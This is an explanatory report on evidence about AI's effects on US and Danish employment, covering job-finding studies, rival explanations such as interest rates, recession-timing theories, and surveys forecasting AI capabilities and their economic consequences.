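Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Unemployed people from these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, while workers were losing or leaving jobs no faster than before. In the formula above, *f* fell and *s* stayed the same.

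Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), distinguished in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* between people who almost always have a job and those who also work steadily but are unemployed more often. In the recession that began in late 2007, the chance of finding a job fell by 19 percentage points for the first group and 10 for the second. Between November 2022 and September 2025, it fell by 13 points for the first group and only 2 for the second. An ordinary slowdown would have hurt the two groups more evenly.

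Among people with steady careers, the chance of leaving unemployment fell most for those in exposed occupations. But few of the unemployed are such workers. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated that this group accounted for at most about a third of the overall decline between July 2023 and March 2026, while workers in less exposed jobs accounted for about half. AI could explain why an unemployed financial analyst is struggling to find work, but it is unlikely to explain why a construction worker is.

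Their measure of exposure is based on the text of AI patents and predates ChatGPT, so it may misclassify some occupations. They also found only a modest decline in job finding among people new to the labour market, which seems to conflict with the Stanford results. This is partly a matter of definition, because new entrants include school leavers looking for shop work as well as graduates hoping to become programmers. A graduate who takes a shop job instead is counted as having found work.

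Losing a job may hurt middle-aged workers most. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs found people displaced by AI took about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over suffered most. Only a few experienced workers have been displaced, so this is compatible with the Stanford finding that experienced workers as a whole have kept their jobs.

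### Studies that found little or no effect

Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the class of 2026 had unusual trouble finding work. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Graduate unemployment is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also checked whether young graduates had fared worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

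Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in any of these comparisons. They then included the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who want a job but are not looking for one. This raised the graduate unemployment rate by almost 2 points, but they still found no significant rise in 2026. They thought the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough companies used AI for an effect on graduates to appear.

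The finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out a moderate rise in unemployment among recent graduates, because the survey includes so few of them each month that the economists might not be able to distinguish such a rise from chance. But a collapse in graduate employment of the kind some executives predicted for 2026 should have been visible.

The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly looked for effects across the whole workforce. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in exposed occupations would fall. They reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the shares of workers with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen either. An update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear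 link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Denmark has better records than the United States for this purpose because researchers there can link surveys of individual workers to government data on their pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, journalists and customer support staff. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Neither comparison showed any effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, much less than people saved in the experiments.

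The Danish study measured the effect of adopting AI more directly than the American studies, which infer it from people's occupations. But its data end in 2024, when workplace AI was far weaker than it is now. It would also miss some job losses. If every translation agency loses customers to free chatbots, agencies that use AI and those that don't may both shrink, and comparing them would not reveal the shared loss.

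### How the results can all be true

Much of the disagreement arises because economists count different things. The table shows four hypothetical graduates who would have become programmers if a company had not replaced its junior jobs with AI.

| What the graduate does instead | Young people in exposed jobs (payrolls) | Official unemployment (household survey) | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a café | One fewer | No change | No change |
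| Keeps applying for programming jobs | One fewer | One more | No change |
| Gives up looking for work | One fewer | No change | No change |
| Gets a junior job, then loses it to AI and looks for another | One fewer | One more | One more |

All four count towards the fall in the payroll records, but two appear as unemployed and only one as a layoff. The third person would be among Fairlie and Wu's "sidelined unemployed" if she still wanted a job.

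A graduate who takes a café job instead of an exposed one widens the gap in the Stanford measure twice, by making the exposed group smaller and the comparison group larger. Suppose that 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in others, but ten move from the first group to the second. The groups then have 90 and 110 people, and employment in exposed jobs is 18 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That is almost the 19 per cent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, yet nobody in the example is out of work. The real groups are not the same size, and some young people have certainly become unemployed, but the example shows why such a gap need not produce a jump in graduate unemployment.

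Young workers in the most exposed jobs are also too few to affect national figures much. Atkinson and Yamco, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that even if the whole decline in their employment had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national rate by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. The Budget Lab looks at workers of all ages, so it could easily find stability while these young people were struggling.

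A graduate who takes a café job instead of a programming job is still worse off, even though the unemployment rate doesn't change. Graduates who don't get an entry-level job in their field may earn less for years and never gain the practical knowledge that protects experienced staff. None of these studies has followed young people long enough to measure these effects.

### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

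AI's effect on employment is hard to measure because interest rates were rising when ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, and took them from near zero to more than 5 per cent by July 2023. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and they particularly hurt technology companies whose investors expect profits far in the future. A company that stops expanding usually stops recruiting beginners before it dismisses anyone, so young programmers would have struggled to find work in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

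Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes this case and cites what businesses told the Federal Reserve's regional banks in January 2026. Most said AI was having a limited effect on employment and expected a larger one in later years. A staffing company in the Boston area said AI had played no part in some recent layoffs, while an IT company said it had paused hiring as it considered using AI instead.

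Over-hiring is the other main possible explanation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people worked and shopped online much more, and technology companies recruited heavily to serve them. When demand returned to normal, these companies had more staff than they needed. In the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI*, an economist acknowledges this boom but still thinks the rise in unemployment among graduates and in exposed jobs reflects a lasting change in the labour market, not only an ordinary downturn.

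The starting point of a comparison can make a large difference. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. April 2023 came just after the hiring boom, so a comparison from that month includes any correction that followed. Using the 2005 to 2019 trend avoids this problem but assumes the workforce would keep growing as it used to, which it has not done since immigration fell. Both organizations accept that interest rates and over-hiring may explain part of the shortfall.

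Some evidence counts against the rival explanations. The gap in the Stanford data remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for how strongly rising interest rates affected different jobs. It kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. By November 2022, employment of young people in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level relative to other young workers. It then kept falling, which the end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain.

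The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) estimates how much each of five factors contributed to worsening conditions for young workers between April 2023 and December 2025. A general fall in job openings accounted for the largest share. AI also contributed, especially for new graduates, but the paper measured it by openings for AI-related jobs. This is an indirect measure of work lost to AI, since a bank can replace its clerks with a chatbot without advertising for an AI specialist.

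AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, because the losses continued after the other causes had weakened and are greatest where people use AI to automate. It has probably not been the main reason for weak hiring overall, because people in jobs that AI can hardly do are also finding work more slowly. How much of the 19 per cent gap is due to AI is unknown. Education accounts for part of it, so it is risky to attribute all or even most of the gap to AI.

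### Waiting for a recession

The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs argued in October 2026 that this may be why AI has eliminated so few jobs. He went through several decades of data and found that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows.

Briggs found the same pattern across industries and occupations as in clerical and factory work. A gain in productivity from new technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when the national unemployment rate was rising. He also examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Lichtenberg reports that employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. At that rate, an occupation with a million workers would lose about 120,000 additional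 jobs in a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points.

Companies have reasons to wait before cutting jobs. While sales are growing, a manager who automates part of the work can use the spare staff to serve new customers. Dismissing people is unpleasant and disrupts the work of those who remain. When sales fall, the company has to save money anyway, and the manager can lay off the staff whose work a machine can already do. A year earlier, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, also of Goldman Sachs, had cited a similar explanation, that companies use recessions to restructure and lay off people in less productive areas.

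The evidence for this pattern is limited, resting largely on four recessions, one of which, in 2020, began with a pandemic. Factory work shrinks in a recession even without new machines, because people put off buying cars and furniture. Routine jobs did not return when demand recovered, which points to automation, although companies could also have moved some of that work abroad. AI may also spread differently from earlier technology, since a company can start using a chatbot without buying expensive equipment.

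If Briggs is right, we should expect a quiet labour market in 2026 before large losses, but we should expect the same if AI is never going to cause large losses. The political writer Richard Hanania takes the second view. Lichtenberg reports that Hanania pointed to ordinary interest rates and to world growth of 2.9 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than in the 2010s, and said it was hard to see any movement towards the unemployment that Dario Amodei had predicted. Hanania listed eight reasons why managers might keep staff whose work AI can do, including having people to boss around and someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

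Hanania's reasons are plausible for a profitable company, but they would not protect workers for long in an unprofitable one. A manager who keeps surplus staff for companionship or status in a good year is the most likely to have staff to cut in a bad one. Hanania's explanation of why employment has held up so far is therefore compatible with Briggs's forecast, even though the two men draw opposite conclusions.

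Berger expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment, with or without AI. A recession could make AI's effect very hard to identify, because millions of people may lose their jobs at once, as in 2008 and 2009, and employers will again give whatever reasons suit them.

Goldman Sachs economists expect the economy to grow by 2.4 per cent in 2027, with few layoffs and little hiring. They expect AI displacement to have a larger effect in the years after that, even without a recession. If growth continues through 2028 and 2029 and layoffs in exposed jobs stay as low as they are now, the theory that companies are only delaying layoffs will look much weaker.

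### Data that would separate the causes

American researchers mostly guess from people's occupations who is affected by AI. They would learn more if they knew which companies had adopted it, when, and for which tasks, and could link this to the pay records of everyone who worked there. Employers already report each worker's earnings to state governments for unemployment insurance, but most states do not ask for occupation or hours. Adding those two items would let researchers see whether a company that automated its customer support then hired fewer beginners than a similar company that did not.

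They would also need to follow the people companies did not hire. Tax and education records could show whether 2026 computer science graduates earn less at 30 than 2016 graduates did, and whether they eventually got the jobs they trained for. AI will have delayed their careers if they catch up within a few years, but if they do not, the loss will be much larger than any 2026 unemployment figure reflects.

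Changes in the economy will provide another test. If high interest rates caused the gap, hiring of young people in exposed jobs should recover along with other hiring as borrowing gets cheaper. If AI caused it, other hiring should recover first and the gap should remain, particularly in companies that use AI most. After a recession, researchers should check whether companies rehire when sales return. Companies that made ordinary cuts do, whereas a company that has automated the work can meet the same demand without bringing people back. That comparison needs records from before the recession, so governments would have to start collecting them while unemployment is still low.

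## How capable AI will become, and how soon

Up to late 2026, people used AI for some of the tasks in many jobs, but there was no job in which they used it for every task. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this finding from Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic and studied how people use its AI, Claude. People who expect new work to replace the old assume that AI will keep leaving plenty of tasks to humans, while those who expect most paid work to end assume that it will eventually do nearly all of them. Korinek and Restrepo argue that wages could then fall to the cost of running the machines. Forecasts of when AI might be able to do nearly all tasks range from 2027 to the next century.

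### Two questions, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 the same question about every occupation.

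| What machines could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers' forecast dates for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are 69 years apart. The dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and both excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to who happened to reply.

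Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may not have pictured physical work until they thought about occupations. Others may have ignored the instruction and imagined employers actually replacing everyone. That misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes the later date as one that requires "economic deployment".

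The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Some researchers were asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50 per cent, and they put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance at fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight to arrive at 2047.

Some of the researchers' more specific forecasts have already proved wrong. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve famous open problems, and they thought it would be able to wire a new house before it could do either. AI did both mathematical tasks within about three years.

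### Amodei's warning

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much earlier dates. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, and it would reach 10 per cent only if about ten million more Americans were out of work.

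The earliest date in Amodei's warning has passed without anything like the rise in unemployment he described, but the latest is more than three years away. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 11 per cent since ChatGPT's release, far less than the half he warned of. According to Axios, he and others feared that companies would first stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and then replace the staff who remained. Weak hiring with few layoffs looks like the beginning of that sequence, though it has other explanations. Amodei said only that AI "could" have these effects, so low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

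Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January 2026. In May he suggested that people could prosper by doing the tenth of a job that AI could not do. In June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a basic income.

McCrory, Amodei's head of economics, wrote the following month that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Unemployment had risen no more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei's warning extends almost three years beyond McCrory's forecast. McCrory also accepted that his reasoning might fail if AI began to automate innovation.

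### Whether AI will speed up its own development

All members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think AI will probably automate AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this threshold as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters put the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

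Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent. They published quickly and warned of possible errors.

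Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 that full automation would make most people better off and now works at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both men on 27 November how likely AI was to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

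They differ mostly over whether better AI can keep improving AI without many more chips or much more data. Suppose AI's abilities double in the first twelve months, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take

12 × (1 − q¹⁰) / (1 − q) months

If each doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the last (*q* = 0.7), all ten take a little over three years. If each takes 20 per cent longer because the easy discoveries have already been made (*q* = 1.2), all ten take about 26 years. The first doubling takes the same time in both cases, so a burst of progress at one company in 2026 can't show which path AI is on. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in the faster path.

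The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress in some respects and underestimated it in others. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure the group later revised to about 75 per cent. But in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding AI had improved faster in the previous few months than the group had expected.

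Most other forecasters have been too cautious. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results are a good reason to doubt the 2047 date, but they are weaker evidence for 2027, because forecasters who are right about the next 18 months can still be wrong about a feedback loop that has barely begun.

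The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast that November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly leave everyone without a job. How quickly employers would adopt such AI is an economic question, and economists disagree about it even when they assume the same AI capabilities.

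### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected separate forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

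They described three levels of AI that the world might reach by 2030. They counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Probability, average economist |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; cars drive themselves anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
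| Rapid | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks; outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 per cent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent. These figures may already be too low, since respondents to a similar survey in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely. Their economic forecasts were hardly different, though.

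Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. The table gives the economists' median answers for 2050.

| Forecast for the United States in 2050 | Slow | Rapid | Overall, without assuming a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation rate | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Workers' share of output | 52% | 45% | 50% |
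| Median household income, after inflation | $91,864 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

Like most of the European economists who answered the 2023 panel, these economists expected little change in unemployment. They did expect many people to leave the labour force. Participation was about 62 per cent when Karger and colleagues wrote, so the rapid scenario implies a fall of 7 percentage points. To estimate how much of that is due to AI, they subtracted the fall in the slow scenario, which they attribute mostly to ageing and other causes:

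(59.2 − 55.0) / (62 − 55.0) = 60%

The 4.2-point difference amounts to 11 million of about 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round these results to "roughly half" of the fall and 10 million jobs.

AI's share could be larger. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projects labour force participation of 62.2 per cent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Compared with that projection, the rapid scenario would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labour force. Some of the economists may have included effects of AI even in the slow scenario, or they may be more pessimistic than the Budget Office about ageing and immigration.

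The forecast of 6 per cent unemployment also makes the rapid scenario look milder than it is, because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. With 55 per cent of adults in the labour force and 6 per cent of those unemployed, 51.7 per cent of adults would have jobs. If the people who are in the labour force in the slow scenario but not in the rapid one kept looking for work instead, unemployment would be about 13 per cent. That is within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 per cent, though two decades later than he warned.

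The economists still did not expect anything like the end of paid work. In the rapid scenario, they thought the typical household would be richer than in the slow one, but workers would receive a smaller share of output. They expected office and professional jobs to continue to employ about a fifth of the workforce, factory work and skilled trades to shrink from 13 to 8 per cent, and service and care jobs to grow. Amodei, by contrast, expects office workers to suffer first. The economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

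The economists were very unsure of their forecasts. The median economist's 80 per cent range for labour force participation in the rapid scenario ran from 45.5 to 61 per cent. At the lower end, about 45 million fewer adults would be in the labour force than at today's participation rate.

The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and kept answers from only 121, about 2.5 per cent. They gave more weight to economists from under-represented regions and levels of experience, but people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 "leading economists", but only two came from the group recruited for being well known, such as Nobel laureates.

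### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham, who later helped to organise the economists' statement of July 2026, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI, not economics. But Karger and colleagues found that the people they surveyed disagreed mainly about economics.

| Economist | Chance of rapid AI progress | Participation if progress is rapid | Participation if it is not | Average forecast |
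|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 55% | 59% | 58.6% |
| Ben | 40% | 55% | 59% | 57.4% |
| Carla | 14% | 50% | 57% | 56.0% |
| Dev | 14% | 60% | 61% | 60.9% |

Carla and Dev agree about AI but end up almost 5 points apart because they disagree about what it would do to the economy. Their gap is much larger than the 1.2 points between Ana and Ben, who disagree strongly about AI.

Karger and colleagues measured this with variance, the average squared distance of possible outcomes from their mean. They divided the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts:

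| Source of variance in participation forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Almost all the disagreement between them is about the effects of a given level of AI. Some thought companies would take decades to reorganise, as they had with electricity, and some expected more new jobs than others did.

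The 2050 result probably exaggerates how much of the disagreement is about economics. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2050, and Karger and colleagues' method would count that as disagreement about the economy. This problem hardly affects the 2030 forecasts, where disagreement about effects is also far larger than disagreement about AI progress.

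The description of "rapid" progress is also broad enough that one economist might imagine AI that barely meets it while another imagines AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it mattered little, because economists who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

Disagreement about the scenarios has a small effect partly because the economists expected participation to differ by only about 4 points between slow and rapid progress, so their result does not show that AI's abilities matter little for jobs. Someone who expects wages to collapse once AI can do everything would care far more about how likely each scenario is. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than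 1 per cent in ten years with a scenario of Korinek's in which the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. The gap comes largely from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

### Tests before 2030

Events in 2027 will test the fastest forecasts. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of that year, without having deliberately slowed down, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been wrong. If AI does most of the research but progress stays at about twice its old rate, Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop will look justified. Erdil also expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If robots improve much faster than that, physical jobs would be automated sooner.

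Researchers could also test whole occupations directly, which would avoid the confusion in the 2023 survey. They could choose occupations at random, including physical ones, and have AI do all the work for several months. They would record every task that still needed a person and the full cost, including supervision and mistakes.

According to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), McCrory proposed two signs that would suggest his reassuring view no longer held: unemployment rising faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, and expert knowledge becoming less valuable to people working with AI agents. At present, people who know a subject well get better results from Claude and recover more easily from its mistakes. If novices began to do equally well, the people directing AI would no longer need to contribute much.

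The economists' disagreement will take longer to settle, because very capable AI must first exist and employers must have had time to use it. Participation fell from 62.6 per cent in January 2025 to 61.8 per cent in November 2026. At that pace it would be about 60.4 per cent at the start of 2030, between the economists' overall forecast of 61 per cent and their rapid forecast of about 59 per cent. But retirement and lower immigration also reduce participation, so the rate among people aged 25 to 54 would be a better guide. If AI could do nearly all of an occupation's work for several years and its workers aged 25 to 54 kept their jobs or found others at similar pay, that would be strong evidence for the economists who expect a mild effect.
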